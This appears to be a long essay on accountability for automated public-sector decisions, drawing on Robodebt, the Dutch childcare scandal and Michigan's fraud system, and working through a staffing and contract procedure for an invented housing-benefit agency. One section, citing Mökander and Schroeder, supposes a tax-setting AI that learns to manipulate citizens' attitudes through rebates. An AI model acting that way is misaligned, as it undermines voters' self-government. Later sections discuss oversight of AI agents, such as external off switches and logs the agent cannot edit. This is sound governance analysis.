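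An official who deceives colleagues can defeat such a safeguard. Withnell concealed the averaging from people whose job was to examine it, and he might have concealed test results too. An agency can make such deception harder, though not impossible, by having someone outside the project choose the cases and report the results directly to whoever must accept responsibility.

Ignorance is easier to prevent than dishonesty, and it seems to have caused much of the damage. The Commission blames the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, as well as an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior manager. It also quotes the judge who had approved the earlier settlement, who thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. If he is right, requiring officials to know what they were accepting would have done more good than threatening them with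 punishment.

It is much less clear that the willingness condition would have stopped leaders who expected no consequences. The Commission made its findings against Withnell eleven years after the conduct it criticised, and by then he had retired. Taxpayers paid the compensation. Rutte's government resigned, but he returned as prime minister. A leader who knew all this in advance might still have willingly signed for a scheme that promised A$1 billion in savings. The condition would have deterred such a leader only if the consequences had been quick and certain, which a signature cannot ensure.

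The requirement might still have helped by giving other people a chance to refuse. An official at Social Services who had read the 2014 legal advice could not honestly have accepted responsibility for averaging. Her refusal would have forced somebody to deal with the advice before the launch. This would not have worked if her superiors could have asked a more compliant colleague instead, or if she had not known that the scheme used averages.

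The ability condition may also rule out a system that Australia uses now. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, says that the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, has criticised a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The Centre says that the tool often underestimates their needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct its results. If so, an assessor who visits a frail man and sees that his result is wrong can tell him so but cannot change it. To meet the condition, the agency would have to let her, or somebody she can reach quickly, correct the result.

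### Harm that came from policy

Some of the worst harm did not depend on automation. Dutch officials could have applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand, and the fraud team chose the 300 families without the risk model. Michigan's legislature set the penalty at four times the benefits. Australian officers had sometimes used averages before Robodebt, and the government did not need a computer to ask people to disprove old debts. The principle limits automation, so it would have left all these policies in place.

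Automation did increase the number of people the policies harmed. An Australian officer who wrongly relied on an average might have created a few false debts in a year, while the software could issue thousands in a week. Michigan's penalty was harsh even for people who had cheated, and the software imposed it on thousands who had not. Limiting automation would have spared many of these people, but the policies would still have been bad.

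The Dutch case gives little reason to think that officials will soften a harsh rule once they have to explain it to the people it hurts, as defenders of the principle might hope. Officials and judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, and they could easily explain that a parent had not proved she had paid her full share. They were therefore able to answer for the rule, and many of them were apparently willing to. Parents needed a different rule, which parliament could have enacted and the court finally supplied in 2019.

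## Should an agency give up a more accurate system because nobody can answer for it?

Dutch officials could answer for the all-or-nothing rule, and it still ruined families. Conversely, a system that nobody can answer for might make better decisions than officials do. If an agency follows the principle and gives up such a system, some people will suffer mistakes that the system would have avoided.

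Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recounts that the US city of Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes much less often. The principle would not have required the city to give up the tool. Anyone who digs up a pipe can see whether it is defective, so officials could have known how often the tool was right and defended its use to residents. The decision is harder when nobody can check the results so easily.

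### Accuracy and consistency

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks automation can make government fairer as well as faster. In The Regulatory Review's *Empathy in an Automated State*, he argues that algorithms are less open to corruption than officials, and that adjusting a biased algorithm mathematically is much easier than ridding officials of unconscious bias. He admits that an automated government would lack a human touch, so he proposes a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Civil servants freed from paperwork would listen to people facing life-altering decisions.

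This right does little to help people if the civil servant who listens to them cannot change the decision. The woman whose housing benefit stopped could tell a sympathetic official that the man at her address is her brother, but she would still have no money for the rent if the official could not restore the benefit.

Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider harm to society. He finds that none supports a general right. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese agrees and quotes some of Huq's comparisons with human officials. Officials often give no reasons, as when police stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court refuses to hear appeals. A hurried official who dislikes a claimant may humiliate her more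 than a machine would. If an algorithm is flawed, Huq thinks people are owed a better one. He calls this a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" and wants courts to enforce it.

Much of this is compatible with the principle, which permits fully automatic decisions. Huq's right depends on people who can answer for a system, because someone has to test it and be able to answer a court's questions about the tests. The disagreement is about individual cases. Huq's standard for calibration is broader than the statistical one and includes due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 300 of every 1,000 people with a score of 30% turn out to have made false claims. But even a perfectly calibrated score does not show which people are among the 300, so it is not a reason to stop anyone's payments.

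Huq's examples of unexplained decisions are also weaker than they look. A court can later ask a police officer why he stopped someone, and when the Supreme Court refuses an appeal, the lower court's decision and any reasons it gave still stand.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using human failings as an argument for automated decisions, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is reasonable for hardship claims, but it hardly applies to calculating a pension. Officials who are capable of compassion also may not show it.

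It also matters which officials the agency compares the system with. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, asks whether a system should have to outperform the average official, outperform those with the best records, or make as few errors as possible. He discusses VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk that victims of gender-based violence will be attacked again. A system might easily outperform the average overworked official and still do worse than the same official would with half as many cases. An agency that makes only the first comparison may credit the software with an improvement that more staff would also have brought.

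### Mistakes that get corrected

Accuracy usually means how often the first decision is right. But people have to live with the final decision, which also depends on how many mistakes the agency corrects. A hypothetical agency has 100,000 cases. Its officials can explain their decisions, so people know what to contest, but nobody can explain the decisions of either of the two systems it might buy.

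| | Officials | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 5,000 (5%) | 3,000 (3%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes corrected | 3,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Mistakes that remain | 2,000 | 2,700 | 900 |

System A makes far fewer mistakes than the officials but leaves 700 more people with a wrong decision. For *N* cases, an error rate *e* and a correction rate *c*, the number of remaining mistakes is:

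$$\text{remaining mistakes} = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

System A leaves as many mistakes uncorrected as the officials do when 3,000 × (1 − *c*) = 2,000, so the agency would have to correct a third of the system's mistakes, much less than the 60% that the officials achieve. The agency might therefore do best by keeping the system and making its decisions easier to contest. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right is useful only if people can find out what went wrong. Robodebt's victims could appeal, but tribunals corrected very few of the debts.

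The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, although one lost pension is worse than several late letters. It also leaves out how long corrections take and who is affected. A family may have lost its home before it wins an appeal. The system's mistakes may all fall on people who live with a sibling, while the officials' mistakes may be scattered at random. Real agencies also rarely know their correction rates, because they can't count the mistakes that nobody has found.

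System B is a bigger problem for the principle because it leaves fewer than half as many mistakes as the officials do, even though nobody can answer for it. A defender of the principle therefore can't argue that answerable agencies make fewer mistakes in the end. They can say that the state owes an explanation to the 900 people whom System B would wrong, but if the agency keeps its officials, 1,100 more people will end up with a wrong decision, and the agency will owe them a justification too.

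### Freedom from officials' will

Some philosophers value automation for political reasons, whatever its accuracy. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the theory that people are unfree when they depend on somebody else's arbitrary will. A slave whose master never interferes with her is still unfree, because he could. Officials with discretion have a smaller power of the same kind. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", for example, decides largely for himself whom to search. Software has no will, so nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that the reasons for supporting the rule of law are also reasons to support automating the application of law.

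They consider the objection that software only carries out the will of whoever installs it. They reply that even then, people are better off under general criteria fixed in advance than under case-by-case decisions, because they know what to expect. They add that automation reduces domination further if the people's representatives control it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept.

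This is a strong case for software that applies published rules, and the principle allows such software. The case is much weaker for a system that nobody can explain, because a claimant cannot plan her life around a rule that nobody can state. If she doesn't know whether moving in with her brother will raise her fraud score, she may be as anxious as if she depended on an official's mood. Automation also doesn't remove discretion, because designers have to decide what vague laws mean, as the Dutch student finance system showed.

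Sparks and Jayaram themselves point out that automation may take away a kind of blame that makes citizens and officials a little more equal. Citizens can blame and resent an official, and she is vulnerable to their blame. They can criticise a program but can't sensibly resent it, and its designer may say that she could not have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether a democratic community needs this kind of blame. An agency can preserve some of it by letting software apply the rules while a person whom citizens can reach answers for its decisions. Claimants would then not depend on a caseworker's mood, and they would still have somebody to blame.

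### Tragic choices

In some cases it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients. Whichever she chooses, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls such choices tragic and thinks they are common in public life, where agencies must divide scarce resources.

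When every option sacrifices something of value, people can pretend that nothing was sacrificed, delegate the choice, or make it themselves and bear the guilt. Delegating to another person only moves the distress to them, as with the moderators who view traumatic posts on behalf of Facebook's users. Delegating to a machine avoids this because a machine feels no distress. But Danaher thinks we lose this advantage if we insist on tracing responsibility back to a human, so we should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. He even suggests that an opaque system may be preferable, because stating exactly how it weighs one life against another would bring the burden back.

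He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a choice to a system. Insurance funds could compensate people for serious harm that nobody expected.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not have made it blamelessly themselves, and that it is often unfair to hold people responsible for tragic choices at all.

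Danaher is right that nobody should punish an official for choosing between two families in equal need. But an agency can spare her blame and still give the families someone to question. Danaher cites a European Commission report that separates a culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame, from an accountability gap, in which nobody can give a public account of the harm. For example, if three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots, nobody is to blame for who loses, but someone can explain why they drew lots and show that the draw was fair.

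Agencies should reject the part of Danaher's proposal that accepts opacity. Suppose software refuses a family a council flat. The family may have lost to another in equal need, or the software may have recorded the family's three children as one. If nobody can find out how the software weighed the applications, nobody can tell whether the refusal was a tragic choice or a clerical error.

### A state that falls behind

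In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier discuss what could happen to states if AI becomes able to do most of people's intellectual work. They warn that a government might use AI to watch and control its citizens or, at the other extreme, might lose authority because it can't keep up with private groups that use AI.

One objection to the principle is that agencies that follow it may fall behind. A tax office that automates only what its staff can explain may face companies that use software to look for new loopholes every day. Caution also harms people in ordinary times. A disabled man who waits two years for the correct payment is seriously harmed, but this harm isn't included in error rates.

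A government can follow the principle and still use some opaque systems. A tax office can use an opaque program to choose which companies to audit, provided that the auditors then establish from the evidence what each company owes. It can also hire people who understand its systems, which increases how much it can automate and still answer for. Automating too quickly can reduce that capacity if staff forget how to do the work. The principle disadvantages poor countries with few trained officials the most, because they cannot easily build this capacity and may also have the longest queues.

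### When the aims escape control

So far the objections have concerned individual decisions, but AI could also help to make policy. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a country that agrees to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system find the best taxes for doing so. Politicians choose the measure of inequality, what the system may change, such as tax rates and exemptions, and the data it can use. The system then tries different taxes on different groups, observes how people respond, and keeps adjusting the policy to reduce inequality further. Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend this, but they cite research on similar ideas, including simulations of AI-designed taxes.

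They assume the system works as intended. An official might be able to explain every tax bill by applying that month's rates, but the system pursues equality at the expense of other values, such as individual freedom, and treats citizens as experimental subjects. It also learns how to change their attitudes. Suppose it finds that people accept a high tax on savings after two years of small rebates, and starts giving rebates for that reason. Voters were supposed to set the system's aims, but if they then endorse the tax, it is unclear how far they have made up their own minds.

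Mökander and Schroeder think that demands for fairness, transparency and accountability could make this worse, because they rest on the same belief that society can be calculated and managed. They are partly right, since better monitoring would give the system more data on how to influence people. But they also see an advantage in that politicians would have to state their aims precisely and the public could debate them. In a related point about Sparks and Jayaram's argument, they say that inconsistent enforcement has softened the effect of many laws, and that people may find they dislike those laws once a machine applies them strictly.

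The principle requires somebody to answer for the whole system, including its aims, so being able to explain the tax bills would not be enough. A citizen can compare an automated benefit decision with what an official would have decided. Bello y Villarino points out that this comparison is impossible when a system designs policies that people could not have designed. He concludes that people must test such systems in real conditions, set their objectives and limits, and decide how to turn their suggestions into policy.

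Bello y Villarino's example of a school system shows why setting the objectives once is not enough. One policy would improve the results of rich and poor pupils by 10% each, and another would improve rich pupils' results by 7% and poor pupils' by 9%. If officials have told the system to offer only policies that reduce inequality, it will discard the first, although both groups would do better under it than under the second. He would have the system show officials both policies and state which objective the first one violates. Officials could then choose the first policy and reduce inequality in some other way.

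A parliament could treat the tax system similarly by voting on each change the system proposes. The system would learn more slowly, and its proposals might still be manipulative, but members could ask what the rebates were for.

### Systems too good to check

Even where the aims are clear, agencies may give people too little time to check what software recommends. An essay published by AUSPUBLAW describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI for rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. The AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a decision. A human referee would sign the decision if she agreed with it. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

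At five minutes each, a referee could sign 36 rulings in the time that one used to take, but many transcripts would take her longer than that to read. The plan also gives her a reason to agree with the AI, because only disagreement leads to an investigation. She might be right to agree if the AI were very accurate, but she could not answer for the ruling.

By 2026 some lawyers no longer trusted the human decision as a safeguard. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the purposes of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to find other ways to protect human agency because he thinks humans in the loop are no longer enough. His argument is legal rather than empirical, but it is consistent with the experiments in which reviewers failed to prevent discrimination.

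How much more an agency can automate as systems improve depends on the task. Where people can check results without following the reasoning, as with Flint's pipes, it can automate more. With predictions about people, or judgements of hardship, a better system may be no easier to answer for than a worse one. An agency that follows the principle then has to accept more avoidable mistakes as systems improve. If a future system cut mistakes in the invented agency to 100, the agency would have to justify 1,900 extra mistakes by its officials.

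An agency could lose less accuracy by using the powerful system to find a rule that people can understand. The system's results might show that a shared address is a poor sign that two people are a couple and that a joint bank account is a good one. Officials could test the rule, put it in a simple program and answer for the results. They would probably still lose some accuracy, and for some tasks no simple rule will work well.

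Agencies could also use AI to check AI. Bello y Villarino imagines software that monitors officials and alerts people when a decision departs from previous practice, and an agency could use the same software to monitor another program. But two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, an official still has to know which output to trust.

### An absolute limit, or one that can be outweighed?

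If the principle were an absolute limit, it would forbid every system that nobody can answer for, however much good the system did. The main advantage is that an agency could not use the benefits to justify an exception. Agencies that want to save money tend to be easily persuaded of automation's benefits, as Robodebt showed, so a limit they could exceed whenever they thought the benefits were large enough would not restrain them much. The US memorandum on high-impact AI has this weakness, because an agency can grant itself a waiver.

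But an absolute limit is too strict. A successor to VioGen might predict far better than the police which women are in danger, although nobody could explain its predictions. An absolute limit would forbid the police to use it to decide whom to protect, and some women might die as a result. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can sometimes justify a loss of self-government, and saving these women is surely such an end.

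The principle is more reasonable as a strong presumption that an agency can overcome only under strict conditions. The benefit must be large, and people outside the project must have confirmed it on real cases. There should be no system that somebody can answer for, even one that needs more staff, that comes close to providing the same benefit. Somebody must also answer publicly for the decision to make an exception, and the permission should expire unless they can justify it again. A minister could then explain why she had allowed the police to use the system and what would make her withdraw that permission, even if she could not explain why it had singled out one woman.

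The principle requires more than naming an owner for each system, because the minister can't just declare that the benefit is large. She has to show that it is, and other people have to be able to reject her evidence.

The presumption should be much harder to overcome when an agency takes away someone's money or freedom. The state then needs a reason that applies to that person, and the system's excellent record with other people is not one. The police may offer a woman protection because of a score that nobody can explain, but they should not detain her partner based on that score alone.

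Even protecting some people can harm others, because officers who guard one woman cannot guard another. A woman with a low score may know about a threat the system has missed, so she needs an officer who can listen to her and send help despite the score.

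## How would an agency apply the principle to a system it wants to deploy?

An agency can apply the principle most cheaply before it signs a contract, while it can still change what it buys. It could take these steps in order:

1. Divide the task into steps and decide what the software would do in each.
2. Name who would answer for each step, and who would answer for the whole system.
3. Test whether these people have enough knowledge, time and authority, and whether they can stop the software.
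4. Ask each of them to accept responsibility for this system and this use, and let them refuse.
5. Where someone fails the test or refuses, let the software do less, or supply whatever is missing and ask again.
6. Repeat the test and the request when the system, the rules, the workload or the people change.

The agency tests whether a person is able to answer for the system before asking them to sign for it, because once it has a signature, it has a motive not to find out that they can't.

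A hypothetical agency decides 200,000 housing benefit claims a year and wants software to take over most of the work.

### Dividing the task and naming people

Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, a study based on interviews with 43 insiders of Danish public administration, describes a range of automation. At one end the software only presents data to an official, further along it suggests a decision, and at the other end it decides alone. An agency can choose a different point on this range for each step of a task. The invented agency's first plan goes to the far end every time:

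| Step | What the software would do | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Fetch incomes and addresses from other public bodies | Data manager |
| Assessing the claim | Apply the benefit rules | Legal manager |
| Deciding | Grant or refuse the claim | Claims manager |
| Acting | Pay the claimant and send the letter | Payments manager |

The head of the agency would answer for the whole system. Schmitz and Bryson argue that when nobody answers for what a bureaucracy does with AI, the cause is how people designed the arrangement. If the agency cannot fill in the last column for a step, it has found such a design flaw before anyone builds the system.

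The data manager is the easiest person to leave out, because the data come from somewhere else. Widlak, van Eck and Peeters, in *Towards principles of good digital administration*, describe a Dutch case where this went wrong. A man they call Piet applied for long-term care for his father. One public body assessed the application, and another charged a contribution of €850 a month, starting three months before the care did. Piet sued, but the judge ruled that the second body could trust the starting date it had automatically received from the first, so it did not have to check whether the money was owed.

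Widlak and his co-authors think whoever makes a decision should be accountable for the data behind it, including data from other organisations. In the invented agency, this means the data manager must be able to ask the tax office where an income figure came from and get it corrected. If the tax office won't agree to this, she can't answer for the figure, and the software should not use it to refuse anyone.

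### Testing people and asking them

The UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior owner with a "coherent and whole-system understanding" of each major process. To find out whether the legal manager understands her part, the agency could give her five disputed claims and have her explain the results to somebody who has never worked there. To find out whether the claims manager can really stop the software, it could have her switch it off one morning during the trial period. If nobody can then pay a claimant for three weeks, she will not dare to use her authority to stop it.

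Next comes the request. The claims manager's acceptance might read:

> I accept responsibility for automatic grants of housing benefit by version 2 of this program, as long as random checks find no more than 2% of them wrong. I will suspend them if the error rate goes above that, and I can do so without anyone's permission.

A manager who declines to answer for a system should give her reasons in writing, and anyone the agency asks in her place should be able to read them. Otherwise the agency could keep asking until someone agreed without knowing those reasons.

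### What five reviewers can answer for

How much time people have is a matter of arithmetic. In the invented agency, a proper review of one decision takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. A review of every decision would take:

$$200{,}000 \times \tfrac{12}{60} = 40{,}000 \text{ hours} = 25 \text{ reviewers}$$

The agency has five reviewers, who can work 8,000 hours between them. Unless it hires 20 more, nobody can answer individually for every decision. So it changes the plan for the third step and lets the software grant claims alone but only suggest refusals, which a reviewer then decides. If 15% of claims end in a refusal, the work divides like this:

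| | Decisions | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Automatic grants | 170,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |

Each refusal now has a reviewer who has examined the claim and can explain the result to the claimant. Reviewers see only about 6% of the automatic grants, so the claims manager can answer for these grants as a group. Suppose the reviewers pick their 10,000 grants at random and find 200 wrong, or 2%. She can then estimate that about 3,400 of the 170,000 grants are wrong, give or take about 450. After the reviewers correct the 200 they found, roughly 3,200 wrong grants remain, and she doesn't know which they are. She should accept the system only if she is prepared to tell parliament this.

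Some of those 3,200 people get too little money, and to them a low grant is a partial refusal. Suppose one grant in ten is for less than the claimant asked for. If the agency wants a reviewer to decide these 17,000 cases too, it needs 3,400 hours but has only 2,000 left. Hiring a sixth reviewer would provide enough time, but would leave only 200 hours, or 1,000 random checks, for all the other grants. The agency might reasonably decide instead to tell these claimants clearly how the software worked out the amount and keep time free for those who object. If 1,000 people object and each case takes half an hour, the random checks fall from 10,000 to 7,500, which is still enough for a good estimate.

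The plan also depends on how thoroughly the reviewers work. Widlak and colleagues also describe the case of Simone, who bought a house in Amsterdam and received tax bills for two. The city took fourteen months to deal with her complaint. Its employees checked the city's own database, which wrongly listed her as the owner of both houses. The land registry would have shown that an investment fund owned the second one. Widlak and colleagues therefore want people to check the citizen's actual situation rather than check the data against itself.

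Reviewing a refused housing benefit claim may mean telephoning the claimant to ask who the man at her address is. Five reviewers can decide 30,000 refusals only if the average review, including any calls, takes no more than 16 minutes, and that pace leaves them no time to check any grants. The agency should measure how long reviews take with real files before the launch.

If the agency instead spread the 8,000 hours over all 200,000 decisions so that it could announce that a human reviews every one, each review would last 2.4 minutes, hardly longer than the caseworker with 210 decisions a day had. A reviewer could answer only for having pressed the button, and the agency would no longer have anyone who could explain the individual refusals.

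The claims manager's error rate would also be unreliable. If reviewers who merely confirm outputs notice one mistake in four, they will find 50 of the 200 wrong grants in the sample. She will then report an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, and believe the system is well within her limit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that human experts occasionally do the software's task by hand for comparison. In the invented agency, reviewers could decide a few hundred of the sampled claims before seeing the software's decisions. The agency should first run a trial with planted mistakes, which Green's proposal would probably require anyway.

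Some changes call for a new test and a new acceptance. If the refusal rate rises from 15% to 20%, perhaps because rents have gone up, refusals take up all 8,000 of the reviewers' hours. If one reviewer leaves and the agency does not replace her, the remaining four can check only 2,000 grants a year. Neither change affects the software, so an agency that repeats the test and acceptance only after a software update would miss both. The UK Government's framework recommends formal reviews at least every quarter. Quarterly reviews would suit the invented agency, because 2,500 random checks are enough to show whether the error rate has doubled.

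### What the vendor's contract must secure

The calculation assumes that reviewers can find out why the software suggested a refusal. In *Automating public services*, Dent (2024) describes a British council that used a commercial program to rate how likely benefit claims were to be fraudulent. The supplier kept the reasons for the ratings confidential, even from the council. The council could not confidently rely on the ratings, which limited the program's usefulness.

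*Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals* (Conticelli, 2026) finds that legal systems still differ on how to balance transparency against a developer's intellectual property, so an agency can't count on the law to settle the question. But Widlak and colleagues insist that the agency remains accountable whatever its contract with the supplier says. It therefore has to get what it needs from the contract, and the principle implies at least four terms.

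First, the agency needs access to the program's rules or, if the program learned from data, to documentation of what it relies on and a copy to test with the agency's own cases. Auditors and courts need the same access, on confidential terms if necessary.

Logs should record the data the software used, the software's version and output, and any changes a reviewer made, because somebody may have to explain the decision years later. The agency should hold the logs itself for at least as long as claimants can contest the decision, so that it does not have to ask the vendor for evidence of the vendor's mistakes.

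The vendor must also give notice of changes. The claims manager accepted version 2, and if the vendor replaces it overnight, she is answering for a program she has never seen. The contract should give her time to test the new version and let the agency keep using the old one until she has finished. Vendors that run one shared version for all their customers may refuse, in which case she should at least be able to suspend automatic grants until she has finished testing.

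The contract's exit terms determine whether anyone can stop the system in practice. If the agency is charged for 200,000 decisions a year whether or not it uses them, it pays twice whenever it hands claims back to officials. The contract should let the agency suspend the software without a penalty, take its data and logs in a usable form, and get the vendor's help while it moves to something else. Councils too small to insist on these terms could buy together.

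### When software can act in other systems

So far the invented agency's software has produced decisions, which people can count and review. An AI agent also acts in other systems. The Government of Canada's guide illustrates the difference with the example of scheduling a meeting. A simple assistant suggests times and a person sends the invitations, while the most autonomous kind of agent monitors everyone's calendar and reschedules the meeting on its own.

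*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that research on chatbots does not apply to AI agents, because people can review each thing a chatbot writes, but an agent acts across several systems without anyone reviewing each action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that agents now perform official acts faster and in greater numbers than any accountable official can review.

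Suppose the invented agency used an agent that took eight actions per claim, such as updating an address or notifying the landlord, for a total of 1.6 million actions a year. Reviewing each action for even one minute would take nearly 17 full-time reviewers, and a reviewer who saw only one action might not understand what it was for.

The agency has to limit beforehand what the agent can do. The Canadian guide recommends that agents only read and draft by default. If an action would change something in a system, a person should confirm it first, unless its impact is demonstrably low and anyone can easily undo it. The agent should not be able to alter the log of its own actions, and the off switch should be outside the agent.

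These limits are harder to set than they sound, because an action can have unintended effects in another system. In one of the guide's illustrations, an agent is allowed only to draft replies to clients and pass on their requests. But the agency's ticketing system automatically marks a request as closed after some of these steps, so during a busy period the agent starts closing requests and some clients don't get the full service. Whoever answers for an agent has to know both what it may do and what other systems do in response to its actions.

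An action is also much harder to undo once it has reached another organisation. Widlak and his co-authors followed the case of Saskia, a Dutch single mother who reported her car stolen in 1998. The police found it the next day and told the vehicle registration authority, but not her. The authority listed her as the owner again, and for years she received tax demands and fines for a car she thought she no longer had.

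In 2014 the police apologised, and the tax authority cancelled what she still owed. But the registration authority refused to change its old records, and the collection agency said it could not refund the fines because it had already passed the money on. An agent with access to several registers could start a chain of errors like this in seconds, and its undo function would not reverse the collection agency's actions.

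Widlak and his co-authors propose central correction, meaning that somebody must be able to correct an error everywhere it has spread. This suggests an extra condition for agents. The invented agency should not let its agent write to another body's register until a named person there has agreed to reverse the entry on request and deal with its consequences. Without that agreement, the agent can draft the entry and an official can send it.

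Current guidance puts more emphasis on naming a person than on what that person can do. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, published in June 2026, requires Australian federal agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents. It suggests including decisions an agent reaches over several steps without human involvement. It also requires effective human oversight, and suggests letting people intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions. In the Australian state of New South Wales, Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) notes that the human's role shifts from completing tasks to managing agents. A good caseworker may be bad at managing agents, so the agency has to test her again for that role.

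Agencies may also be badly organised to apply the principle. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). Specialist units, such as those for data protection, became involved at particular events, such as the start of a project or its first use of a new kind of data. Once they had approved a project, oversight mostly ended. Some officials reduced a project's scope before these units saw it, to avoid trouble.

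Schmitz and his co-authors conclude that agents would produce far too many events for such approvals, so the departments that use the agents must take over much of the oversight. But the officials also said that staff in those departments often had few digital skills and a heavy workload, and saw extra duties as a burden. Six people, all recruited through a course on AI in the public sector, can't represent German administration. Still, if their agencies are typical, the departments' oversight would often fall to people who lack the time or knowledge for it.

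Under the Canadian guide, an agency should be able to pause or deactivate an agent if it is unclear who owns it. When an owner leaves, the agency should pause, reassign or deactivate the owner's agents unless it explicitly transfers accountability to another designated person. This makes automation depend on somebody being in charge but does not require the successor's consent. Pausing an agent that sorts incoming mail is harmless, but pausing one that pays people's rent would be cruel. For essential payments, the agency should find a willing successor before the owner leaves, or give a new head the examination period of a few months suggested earlier.

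### Existing guidance and the missing request

Most of the procedure's other parts already appear in guidance for public bodies. Loi and Spielkamp compared 16 guidelines on public-sector AI, selected from an inventory of 172, with their own account of accountability. The guidelines are strong on internal control. Together they recommend documentation, testing, monitoring, training, contingency plans and, in at least one case, an unbroken chain of responsibility from design to use. An agency that did all this would have much of what it needs for the first three steps and the last.

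Loi and Spielkamp found the guidelines less clear about who may demand answers. Many recommend audit-like checks but don't establish what auditors are entitled to know or what they are liable for. Loi and Spielkamp report no requirement that the people in charge agree to the role beforehand, and their own definition of accountability requires only a willingness to reveal reasons. One researcher did all the coding, with categories taken partly from earlier work on ethics guidelines, so the researcher might have missed a sentence about such consent.

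Widlak and his co-authors recognise the problem of willingness more directly. They take an official's reply that "the computer says no" as a sign that the organisation lacks the "willingness or capability" to take responsibility. They add a requirement to each of three established principles of good administration (due process, accountability and proportionality). Besides factual assessment and central correction, they call for procedural completeness, which means that an agency can tell a citizen which data it used, who owns them and whether they are correct and up to date.

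These requirements would improve the invented agency's plan, especially its first row. However, they treat unwillingness as a failing to correct once a system is running. An organisation is accountable for its decisions whether or not it wants to be, so nobody asks the people in it before the launch whether they are willing to answer for the system. That is the right rule for Simone, who should not have to care whether a city official volunteered, but it doesn't help the official who could have warned the city that its database mixed up owners.

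The UK Government's framework comes closest to covering the whole procedure. It applies both to software that assists officials and to software that decides alone. Besides the senior owner and the quarterly reviews, it recommends independent testing where possible and an accountable officer who answers citizens' queries in real time. It also recommends involving commercial experts early so that supplier contracts reflect the framework, but it does not specify the contract terms.

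Ministers must approve any process in which an algorithm makes a significant decision, and a minister who can approve can presumably refuse. The senior owner has no such choice, because the department assigns her. The framework mentions consent only for the system's end users, who should get enough information to "understand and consent to the decision process". A department could also ask for the owner's consent before the minister decides, and send the minister her reasons if she refuses.
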